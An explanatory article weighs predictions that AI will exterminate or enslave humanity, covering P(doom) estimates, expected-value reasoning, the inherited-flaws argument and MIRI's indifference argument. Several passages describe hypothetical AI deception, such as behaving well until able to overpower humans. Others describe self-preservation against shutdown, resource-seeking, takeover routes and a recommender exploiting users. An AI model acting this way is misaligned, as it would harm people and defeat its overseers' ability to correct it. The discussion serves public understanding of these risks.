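# Predictions that AI will exterminate or enslave humanity: the arguments, why they spread, and how to assess them

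## What the predictions say, and what "expected outcome" means

Predictions that artificial intelligence (AI) will exterminate or enslave humanity are about machines that nobody has built yet. Most concern superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Researchers and company heads have voiced such fears for years, and in September 2026 they made headlines around the world. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk above 10% within the next decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger in the same week.

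Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the chance at 10% to 20% in August and added that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a much higher figure in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*: "More than 50% that we don't have a decade".

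Insiders use the term "P(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who use the word "doom" disagree about what would happen to humans, and they also mean different things when they call doom the expected outcome.

### Extinction, disempowerment, enslavement

Extinction here means the death of all humans. A contributor to *unpicking extinction*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, points out that if humanity slowly changed into something else, *Homo sapiens* would technically be extinct although nobody had killed anyone. Hardly anyone who warns about AI has that kind of extinction in mind.

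Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people may stay prosperous, living on investments or a state income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions and the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to what humans want. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, even though the economy is rich by the usual measures. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could also end in extinction.

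Firms and governments could bring this about without a machine revolt. They would replace people with AI one function at a time, because those that refused would lose to rivals that used it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts them with the older picture in which AI systems suddenly seize control.

Enslavement is a form of disempowerment in which a ruler keeps humans alive and makes them serve, or governs them by force. Unlike the slow economic drift, it requires a ruler with some reason to command living people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as one possible existential outcome, alongside permanent disempowerment and extinction. Such a regime might be run by an AI or by a handful of people who own one.

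Humanity could not recover from any of these outcomes. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm on a huge scale (they suggest roughly a tenth of the world's population) from which humanity could still recover, and "existential" for harm from which it could not. Not everyone follows this usage. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%, and that Elon Musk has put his P(doom) at around 20%. These estimates are similar, but the two men may not be referring to the same event.

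The same person can honestly give several different probabilities. Suppose someone thinks AI systems have a 20% chance of taking permanent control. She thinks half of such takeovers would kill everyone and one in ten would leave people alive but enslaved. Her probability of disempowerment or worse is 20%, of extinction 10%, and of enslavement 2%. If a journalist asks for her P(doom), she could answer with any of the three.

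Readers can easily mistake the estimate in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for the chance that everybody dies. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% by 2070, later raised to more than 10%, that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe. He makes the last part a separate premise. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. A reader who expected AI systems to build a splendid future without us might deny that disempowerment qualifies, though Carlsmith doesn't find that optimism easy to share.

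Dates also get misreported. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) takes p(doom) to mean extinction alone and changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. Harford's remedy, drawn from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. He concedes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die.

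### How developers train a language model

The arguments about doom depend on where an AI's behaviour comes from. The systems behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok are language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of mostly human text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. To predict the text well, the model has to capture grammar and facts, and also the patterns in how people flatter, bargain, lie and console one another. After pretraining, it can continue almost any document, whether the voice is a nurse's or a swindler's.

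Post-training then turns this into a product that behaves as the developer wants. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, has people or other models rate its replies, and adjusts the numbers to favour replies like those that scored well. It also rewards the model for succeeding at tasks with checkable results, such as writing computer code that must pass a test. The developer chooses the text and the rewards, then tests the finished system to find out what they produced. Nobody writes the system's aims into it line by line at either stage. Misalignment means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

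### Four claims that sound alike

In ordinary speech, the "expected outcome" is the result that will probably happen, but in decision theory it is an average over all possible results, weighted by probability. Much of the confusion about doom comes from switching between these two meanings, or between either of them and a weaker claim.

The weakest claim is that doom is possible. Hubinger claims this much when he says "could", and his 10% estimate shows how seriously he takes the possibility. Few people deny it. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whom Broad and Metz quote in *AI could possibly end humanity*, says "We are very far away" and worries much more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. He is judging how distant and how large the danger is, and his view is compatible with a probability above zero.

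Saying that doom is the most likely result is a far stronger claim. Soares makes it, but Hubinger's figure of slightly over 10% doesn't amount to it, since that leaves nearly 90% for everything else. Which outcome is most likely also depends on how finely one divides the alternatives. Someone who gives extinction 40%, disempowerment 30% and a good future 30% can truthfully call extinction the most likely of the three while thinking that humanity will probably survive.

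Then there is the claim that doom is what happens if nothing changes. This one is conditional, and it tends to lose its "if" as people repeat it. The book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025 carries the condition in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To get from a conditional claim to a plain forecast, one also needs the chance that the condition holds:

P(doom) = P(no change) × P(doom if no change) + P(change) × P(doom if change)

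Say that doom is 90% likely on the present course and 10% likely if governments and companies change course. With even odds of a change, the overall probability is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. If the odds of a change are three in four, it falls to 30%. Two people can therefore agree completely about the machines and still be twenty points apart, because one of them has more faith in governments. (It is also rarely clear what "nothing changes" includes. AI companies already do some safety work, and a forecaster has to decide whether they carry on with it.)

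Carlsmith built his estimate from conditional steps like these. He put a 65% probability on it becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan strategically at a high level. Given that, he put 80% on there being strong incentives to build them, and given both, 40% on safe versions being much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use. Those three multiply to about 21%. The rest of the argument lowered the total to roughly 5%, so a person could accept every number and still expect humanity to keep control.

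The remaining claim is that doom dominates the probability-weighted average, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers notes in passing that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't require him to think that extinction is likely, and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

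Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes extinction, a 30% chance that it causes a disaster killing one million people, and a 60% chance that it kills nobody. Humanity's survival is by far the most likely result, at 90%. The average number of deaths is found by multiplying each outcome's deaths by its probability and adding the results. With a world population of 8.2 billion, extinction contributes 820 million deaths to the average and the smaller disaster contributes 300,000. Extinction therefore makes up more than 99.9% of the total, although it is the least likely of the three outcomes. Even if its probability were only 0.1%, it would contribute 8.2 million deaths, about 27 times as many as the smaller disaster. None of the three outcomes would actually kill 820 million people, but a government can use the average to judge how much precaution is worth paying for.

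Whether extinction dominates the expected outcome depends on which effects are counted and how they are scored. A count of deaths leaves out everything good that AI might do. If extinction is scored at −100 and a future in which AI cures diseases and makes people richer is scored at +20, then at a 10% chance of extinction the average is 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 20 = +8. If extinction is scored at −1,000, the average drops to −82. At these odds, extinction outweighs the benefits only if its loss is more than nine times the gain. Someone who counts all the generations that would never be born will easily score the loss that high, but someone who counts only people alive today might not, because they disagree about ethics rather than about the technology.

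Defining an existential catastrophe as a large fall in the expected value of the future, to avoid the quarrel, would make the term too broad. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that it would then include mere bad news, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought.

### Pessimism and fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever people do. It is easy to mistake for deep pessimism. The way to tell them apart is to ask for both the chance of doom if people act to prevent it and the chance if they don't. A pessimist thinks both chances are high, even if they differ, while a fatalist thinks they are equal.

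| Chance of doom if people do not act | Chance of doom if people act | Pessimist? | Fatalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | yes | no |
| 20% | 20% | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | yes | yes |
| 20% | 5% | no | no |

The person in the top row sounds desperate, but she thinks thirty percentage points of the risk depend on what people do. By Gowers's kind of arithmetic, that is about 2.5 billion expected lives, which gives her an enormous reason to act. The person in the row below is much more optimistic about humanity's prospects but has no reason to act.

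You can't tell from a single P(doom) whether someone thinks action would reduce the risk. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 90% if people don't act and 60% if they do, and thinks the two are equally likely. Her overall figure is 75%. A fatalist who puts the risk at 75% whether or not people act also reports 75%.

The test also depends on whose action we mean. Jacob Tsimerman announced just after receiving a Fields Medal that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, he readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more good than mathematicians can. This is ordinary modesty about one's own contribution rather than fatalism, because a fatalist would think the treaty wouldn't help either.

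Soares is about as pessimistic as anyone in public life, yet he does not appear to be a fatalist. He told his interviewer that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade, which can look like resignation. But Business Today also reports his argument that the race between companies makes the danger worse, which implies that people can affect the danger.

### Three positions

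The inherited-flaws argument is that AI trained on human behaviour acquires human vices and applies them with far greater power. The indifference argument is that a superintelligence would have goals unlike ours and would destroy us as a side effect of pursuing them. The sceptical argument is that fears of extermination and enslavement reflect people more than machines.

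## The fatalist argument: AI inherits human flaws and scales them

The inherited-flaws argument starts from the fact that models learn in pretraining from text that describes, often approvingly, much of the harm people have done to one another. According to the argument, if a model picks up our habits from this text and then becomes far more capable than we are, it will treat us as people have treated those who couldn't stop them.

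One of the most careful versions comes from a writer who rejects the fatalist conclusion. Roger Dearnaley (2024), in *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a post on LessWrong, describes the danger in order to explain why AI companies should change their training data. His reasoning fits into five steps:

1. Language models learn by imitating people. Dearnaley describes training as distilling human intelligence into a machine.
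2. Human behaviour includes deceit, prejudice and the pursuit of power. Evolution favoured people who looked after themselves and their close relatives whenever one side's gain had to be the other's loss. A model that predicts people well has to capture this too.
3. Law and mutual dependence keep these traits in check. Most people gain more from trade and cooperation than from robbery, and the police deal with many of the rest.
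4. A superintelligence would escape those checks. It could outwit investigators, out-argue lawyers and defeat armies.
5. So its flaws would act without limit.

According to this argument, an AI with the morals of an average person would be dangerous enough, even if it hated no one. Dearnaley is fairly relaxed about AI with human-level abilities and morals, because the police would have a decent chance of catching a system that broke the law. He worries more about AI whose abilities keep growing while its morals stay the same.

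People who build these systems accept part of this argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes, Dario Amodei writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining. That range includes good motives as well as bad ones.

### Autocracies as experiments

Dearnaley uses history to show what human-like minds do without checks. He writes that every autocracy is an experiment in giving a human near-absolute power, and that almost all of them turn out very badly for everyone except the autocrat and his relatives. He names Pol Pot, Stalin and Idi Amin, and says the horrendous autocracies greatly outnumber the one or two he can think of that weren't dramatically bad for their citizens.

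This analogy is better than most in the debate because it holds the kind of mind roughly fixed and varies the power. But people don't gain power at random. A man who becomes dictator through a coup and a series of purges has already shown that he is unusually ruthless, whereas an AI company tries to select for the opposite traits. The fatalist can fairly reply that many kings who inherited their power were brutal too. Dearnaley doesn't attempt the proper count of rulers needed to tell how much of the cruelty comes from selection and how much from power itself.

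Dictators also had reasons for cruelty that might not apply to an AI. They depended on generals and officials who could overthrow them, so they killed people they suspected of plotting. A completely secure superintelligence would face no such threat. The dangerous period might be while it was still gaining control, when it might have a strong reason to act against humans because they could still switch it off or build a rival.

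Taken alone, the analogy with human dictators also points to oppression, which is a narrower forecast than people usually draw from it. Pol Pot's regime killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population, but it still needed the rest to grow rice. To predict extinction, one has to add the assumption that an AI ruler would not need any subjects, and no human ruler has ever been in that position.

### What the record teaches

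*The 'Bad Parent' Problem* (Beyond Singularity, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, makes a different version of the argument by comparing humanity to a parent who teaches one thing and does another. Developers may give an AI good principles, but it also learns from data about how people actually behave, in which deceit and ruthless competition often bring wealth and status. The post concludes that reliably benevolent AI may be impossible until society stops rewarding such behaviour.

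This anticipates an easy answer to the inherited-flaws argument, namely that developers can simply write down good values and train the AI on them. But it treats text as if it were a recording of behaviour. Much of what people write about fraud comes from judges, journalists and victims, and they call it fraud. A model trained on this material learns that cheating sometimes pays, and also that people condemn it. It can know both without being inclined to cheat, much as a crime novelist can know a lot about poisons. (The comparison isn't perfect. A language model works by producing text of the kinds it has learned to predict, so the gap between knowing how a cheat talks and talking like one is smaller than it is for the novelist.)

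The version that points to slavery and conquest is probably the most vivid. People with better ships, weapons or organisation have repeatedly taken land, labour or both from people without them. The argument is that AI learns from this record, so it will treat us the same way.

The fatalist argument combines two separate arguments. The first is that AI will copy the conquerors described in its training data. But that data also includes the work of abolitionists, memoirs by people who escaped slavery, and a great deal of modern writing that treats slavery as one of the worst things humans have done. The second is that AI will dominate humans because strong parties have historically dominated weak ones. This would apply equally to aliens that had never read human text, so it doesn't support the claim that AI inherits anything from humans. This second argument also depends on what the conquerors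 wanted, which was very often labour.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a related argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he describes AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He says evolution has shown that "anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate". He also says that in the last four years AI agents have shown that they can acquire the will to survive, and that they have already learned to lie.

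Evolution alone doesn't support this argument, because animals descend from ancestors that survived long enough to breed and language models don't. Dearnaley addresses this by arguing that although AI systems aren't alive, developers trained them to simulate living creatures, including those creatures' survival strategies. Experiments are needed to determine whether AI systems show anything like a will to survive.

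Harari also told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that their employers were rich, weak and disunited, and took over the country. Harari calls the story part myth and part history, and complains that leaders who plan to have AI fight their wars never consider that it might take over too. This is a reasonable warning about handing weapons to AI, but the mercenaries already had ambitions when they landed, and the story doesn't explain where an AI would get them. Harari isn't a fatalist, either. He ended his speech by urging leaders to decide now whether their countries will recognise AI systems as legal persons, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed.

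### Mistaking weaknesses for wishes

An AI could also do harm by misreading human flaws, even if it has no vices of its own. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) considers an AI that tries to infer what people value from what they do. People often act against their own wishes, so the AI may mistake a compulsion for a value and then use all its ability to satisfy the compulsion.

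More observation doesn't solve the problem, because different combinations of values and biases can produce the same behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns her values into actions and includes all her biases. Together, R and p determine her policy π, which is what she does in each situation, but knowing π isn't enough to work out R and p. A woman who gambles away her savings may love the thrill and pursue it efficiently, or she may want security but struggle to resist slot machines. In the extreme case, someone who pursues a goal perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets every choice wrong.

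In symbols, with H standing for entropy (a measure of how uncertain we are about something, or how much we would learn by finding it out):

H(R, p) > H(π)

A person's values and planner (the way she turns values into actions) together contain more information than her behaviour does, so even a complete record of her behaviour does not determine her values. The AI needs extra assumptions to infer them. Gorman and Armstrong's example is that a red-faced person shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. People find such assumptions too obvious to mention, and writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

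The paper then simulates a video recommender to show the harm that knowledge of people's weaknesses can do. Every day the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it scores a point if she watches to the end. Five numbers describe the video's content, such as genre and storyline, and five describe its tricks, such as cliffhangers. The user has five matching numbers for her preferences and five for her susceptibility to the tricks. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video's content and her preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. Then:

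Probability that she finishes the video = e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Benefit to her = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

A benefit of zero means she would have been just as well off doing something else. The tricks affect whether she keeps watching but not how much she benefits, and this difference produces the results.

Suppose one video suits her tastes well but has few tricks that work on her (Δ_R² = 0.05, Δ_p² = 0.7). She has a 47% chance of finishing it, and it is worth +5 to her. Another suits her less well but exploits her weaknesses (Δ_R² = 0.15, Δ_p² = 0.1). The recommender chooses this second video, which she has a 78% chance of finishing and which is worth −5 to her.

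Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew everything about a user got her to finish the video about 77% of the time but left her worse off, with an average benefit of about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video she would like best got her to finish it only about 46% of the time, but her average benefit was about +3.

The exact numbers mean little, since the two authors chose the formulas. The recommender exploits the user's weaknesses because that earns it points, not because it is confused about what she values. The confused one would be a designer who took finished videos as proof that people were getting what they wanted, and then built something much more powerful on the same principle. The paper concludes that an AI should learn human values directly, before it learns much about human irrationality. That order would be hard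 to keep with a language model, because it learns what people care about and how to fool them from the same novels and forum posts.

People ruled this way might never feel like slaves. They would get more and more of whatever they couldn't resist, but could still lose control over their future.

### Would a superintelligence want slaves?

The inherited-flaws argument supports predictions of enslavement as readily as extinction because many human vices need living victims. A machine that inherited only our greed might clear people off land it wanted. One that inherited our desire to dominate would need people to dominate, and a vengeful one might keep its victims alive to make them suffer longer.

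People have usually enslaved others for their labour, though. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have little use for human labour. It criticises *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity, because there are much better ways to generate both. The same goes for almost anything else a person can make or do.

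If humans did turn out to be the best source of something, our position would be like that of hens, according to the supplement. Farmers have no better way to get eggs, so they breed hens for output and keep them in whatever conditions make the eggs cheapest. Even this arrangement lasts only until someone finds a substitute, as several start-ups are trying to do for beef. Another page of the supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, makes the point with horses. Cars replaced most of them, and the rest survived because they were still useful or because their owners loved them.

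An AI that began as software in a data centre would need people to run the power stations and repair the machines until robots could do it. Until then, killing everyone would also destroy the AI, and it would have little reason to use force if it could pay, persuade or trick people. In Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the writer Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have no need to enslave us because we are already serving it. His view makes both extermination and enslavement look unnecessary, at least while people remain useful. But a contributor to *Wanted*, a LessWrong thread collecting arguments that AI will need humans, points out that being useful doesn't guarantee being treated well.

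So a machine would need some other motive to run a permanent slave state, most obviously a desire to dominate for its own sake. In humans this desire has a plausible origin, since high status helped our ancestors get food, allies and mates. A language model has no such ancestry, but it might still acquire a copy of the desire from training text that contains the speeches and letters of people who enjoyed ruling others. This is the strongest case for the enslavement scenario, and it is specific to the inherited-flaws argument. But the copied desire would have to survive all the later training for other purposes, and be strong enough for the AI to keep giving food, land and attention to billions of people who produced nothing it needed.

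An AI might also become power-seeking without inheriting greed from anyone. A comment in LessWrong's discussion of *The persona selection model* describes a hypothetical model in training to carry out long tasks. The model learns that information, resources and flattery help with almost all of them, and at first it pursues these things in order to be a better assistant. But working through that justification every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the justification and leaves the pursuit. The AI now seeks resources as an end in itself. This scenario is speculative. It also fits predictions of extermination better than predictions of enslavement, because an AI that wanted as much energy and land as possible would have a reason to push humans aside but no particular reason to keep them.

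A motive for enslavement is much easier to find if a person controls the AI. Dearnaley warns that a superintelligence devoted to the well-being of one small group would probably be as bad as an autocracy for everyone outside that group. The owners would already want to rule, and the AI could serve as their guards, informers and tax collectors, so they would no longer depend on human officials who might refuse an order. This seems a more likely route to enslavement than a machine that has learned to enjoy cruelty, and it would work even if the AI had inherited no human flaws and did as it was told.

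Humans could also lose power without being enslaved. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, which resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone who predicts enslavement has to explain both why AI would come to power and why the peaceful kind of disempowerment won't happen.

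### Where the argument becomes fatalist

Dearnaley's five steps describe what happens if developers leave inherited flaws in place. A fatalist must also assume that the flaws will remain whatever anyone does. People seldom state this assumption, perhaps because "AI learns from us" seems to imply it.

The training text also contains human kindness and restraint. *The Persona Selection Model*, an Anthropic post (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many different characters. Post-training then brings out one of them, the Assistant that users talk to, and refines its personality. On this view, a model learns to portray both swindlers and hospice nurses, and its behaviour depends largely on which character the developer selects. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. The selection can also go badly wrong, as it did in experiments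 where training a model to write insecure code led it to express a desire to harm people. This suggests that good character isn't automatic, but it is also evidence against the idea that the training text alone determines how a model behaves.

There is a tension, too, between learning by imitation and becoming superintelligent. Dearnaley points out that a model trained to predict human writing is learning to imitate people with IQs between 50 and 150. It has never seen the output of someone with an IQ of 1,000, because no such person exists. To get far beyond human ability, developers will probably need other methods, such as rewarding success at difficult tasks. The more of a system's ability comes from those methods, the less safely we can assume that its motives come from us. (That isn't necessarily good news, since the motives it gets instead might be completely alien.)

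Dearnaley doesn't think post-training alone is enough to solve this problem, because it makes bad behaviour less likely without removing the ability, and a suitably designed prompt can bring the behaviour back. He would rather change what the model imitates, but he rejects training it only on stories in which everyone is good. Such an AI would never have encountered real people, and when it met us it might decide that we were impostors or try to change our nature.

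So he proposes a vast artificial training set with two kinds of characters. The humans behave as real humans do, which includes committing crimes. The AI characters always act for the well-being of all humanity, and whenever a human does something selfish and harmful, an AI narrator explains what is wrong with it. Special markers show where an AI character's words begin and end. When people use the trained model, the software starts every answer inside the AI character and stops the output if the model starts to leave that character. The model would understand greed well enough to predict it in others, but would have learned to speak and act only as a character who isn't greedy.

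Dearnaley also suggests having several copies of an AI check one another. If each copy behaves well 99% of the time and the copies fail independently, a majority vote among three would be right about 99.97% of the time, because at least two would have to fail together for the vote to be wrong. A fatalist will have good reason to object to the assumption of independence, since copies that learned from the same data are likely to share blind spots. Dearnaley does say that the calculation depends on avoiding this.

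Parts of the remedy are already in use. Dearnaley (2026), in *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, reports with delight that Anthropic now trains Claude on documents and stories in which an AI does the right thing in difficult situations. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that this kind of material had benefits that persisted through post-training. One reader of Dearnaley's post objected that the model may have learned some stand-in for good values that happens to match them in the tests, and that good behaviour in a weak model with few options is little evidence of how a far more powerful one with many options would behave. The objection is serious, and nobody can test it directly before the more powerful model exists.

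In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose warning made headlines in September, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says it would be a close call if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a median human would want. That is high praise for a chatbot, but it falls well short of Dearnaley's standard, because he argues that we shouldn't trust the median human with unlimited power either.

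### Flawed people would do the correcting

The fatalist replies that the people who choose the training data, rate the answers and decide when a system is safe to release have the same flaws as everyone else. A reader of Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* asks how AI could learn human values when its creators never have. Gorman and Armstrong's work strengthens this argument, since people who rate an AI's answers may reward whatever exploits their own weaknesses, and may not know which assumptions they are passing on.

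Competition makes it worse. Quartz takes Amodei's essay to mean that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Dearnaley's remedy even comes with a price. He estimated in 2024 that his artificial training set would cost around $40 billion, next to roughly $100 billion for training a human-level AI. A company that skipped it could save a great deal of money and time. (The training that Anthropic has adopted is a more modest version, so the real price of a partial remedy may be far lower.)

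But the reply conflicts with the fatalist's own argument. One step in that argument is that law and mutual dependence keep human vices in check. Flawed people built those checks. Legislators who took bribes, for example, have passed laws against bribery. People didn't have to overcome their flaws first, because a good system can use one person's ambition to restrain another's. If flawed people could never correct for their flaws, human society would already look like the autocracies that Dearnaley describes.

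A more careful fatalist would say that those institutions took centuries of trial and error, and that we may get only one try with a superintelligence. This is a much better objection, but it concerns how much time we have and whether we can learn from failures that don't kill us, rather than human wickedness. Dearnaley proposes getting the method working on weaker systems, while the police and the army could still deal with a mistake, and applying the lessons to stronger ones. That could fail if the stronger systems behave in new ways, or if companies move on before the method works, but either failure would depend partly on people's choices.

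Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated how much those choices matter. Transformer reports that he thinks strong political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety, could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". This is one researcher's judgement, but a fatalist has to show that such judgements are wrong, and pointing out that people are selfish isn't enough.

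In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, from March 2026, Dearnaley writes that his estimate of the chance of doom has fallen over the past half-decade, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. But he guesses that the work is only 10% to 20% done and that, on his timeline for superintelligence, it will very likely not be finished in time. He proposes more than doubling the growth rate of the safety field and, if possible, gaining more time.

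## The rival pessimist argument: AI would be indifferent to humans

Dearnaley's fears and hopes both depend on AI resembling the people it learned from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the resemblance is superficial. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals that have little to do with us and to kill everyone in the process, without greed or hatred. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) fault the evidence for this view, but still call Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

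MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) makes the same case more briefly. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Here "expected" means likely, rather than an average over outcomes, since MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon.

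### From training to extinction

The argument begins with the fact that AI companies are trying to meet customers' demand for systems that can finish long, difficult jobs. A system can only finish such jobs if it keeps working towards the result when something gets in its way. MIRI's model for this is the chess program Stockfish, which responds to whatever the other player does by looking for another way to win, though nobody supposes that it hates its opponent. In this thin sense, an AI has a goal if it keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular result, and it doesn't need human desires or emotions to do that.

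Developers can't choose that result directly, though. They can measure what a system does and adjust it until it scores better, but many different goals could produce the same good scores. MIRI compares training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes. That process gave people desires such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than an overriding desire to spread their genes. The taste was a fair guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects an AI to acquire similar stand-ins for what its developers wanted, and to find ways of satisfying them that don't serve the developers' aims once it is capable enough.

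Much of the argument depends on this analogy, which is looser than it looks. MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also stop halfway, examine what they have and change the training, which nobody did during human evolution. MIRI replies that such checks only show how an AI behaves while humans are still in charge. You can't learn whether a man would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game when he knows you are watching. An AI with bad goals would have an obvious reason to behave well until it could overpower humans, so developers might not discover those goals until it was too late to correct them.

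MIRI argues that we should worry even without knowing which goals a superintelligence would have, because most possible goals leave no room for humans, much as most lottery tickets lose. But the number of losing tickets gives the odds only if the draw is random, and AI companies don't pick goals at random. If training can push an AI's goals even roughly in a chosen direction, the huge number of deadly goals matters much less. The lottery comparison therefore depends on the claim that training steers goals badly.

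The claim about resources and survival needs fewer assumptions. Suppose an AI's only goal is to move a ball up a hill. It is more likely to succeed if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it controls more energy and machinery. The same would be true if its goal were to cure malaria or calculate the digits of pi. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals require the same means. The idea has supporters outside MIRI, and Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* relies on it. Some critics, however, deny that a machine would seek to survive at all.

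MIRI sees several ways this indifference could lead to extinction. An AI might take the matter and energy that people live on, or kill us because we could build a second superintelligence with different goals. It might also build self-copying machinery, which could multiply so fast that its waste and heat made Earth uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI compares our position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that if an AI enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, life on Earth would freeze even if the AI wanted nothing from Earth.

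All this assumes that the AI could defeat us. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work round the clock at 10,000 times human speed, getting through almost two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would speed up far less, but it expects such minds to plan carefully and so need fewer experiments. If it is wrong about that, people would have much longer to notice what was happening and respond.

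### Knowing about people without caring about them

The inherited-flaws argument assumes that a model trained on people becomes like people. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They imagine an excellent actress who studies the drunks in a bar until she can predict what each of them will say next. She doesn't get drunk in the process, and getting drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might start confusing drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Humans sometimes predict one another's anger by feeling a little of it, but that works because we all have the same kind of brain. A language model starts out with nothing in common with us, so Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why it should become angry to predict anger.

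On this view, a model can portray a slave owner or a saint, and you can't infer its goals from either performance. This weakens both the inherited-flaws argument and the hopeful reply to it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider training an AI only on kind things people have said, and conclude, "It wouldn't be real." If Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI improve Claude's conduct, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that Claude would act exactly the same way if it had only become a better performer.

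The comparison with the actress is slightly unfair, however, because she had a personality and ambitions of her own before she walked into the bar. A model has no personality before training, so it isn't obvious that it has one apart from the characters it imitates. The comparison shows that a model could imitate people without becoming like them. To show that the model has alien goals underneath, Yudkowsky and Soares need their other claim, that training a system to complete long tasks gives it persistent goals of some kind.

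*If AIs are trained on human data...* accepts that such training makes an AI more likely to care about the things we have concepts for, but adds that "this doesn't help much". It compares the effect to lowering your hopes for a million monkeys at typewriters. If you settle for the first act of *Hamlet* and correct the typing errors, the monkeys' chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. The trouble with this comparison is that everyone already knows the monkeys will fail, while people dispute whether training on human data is that hopeless.

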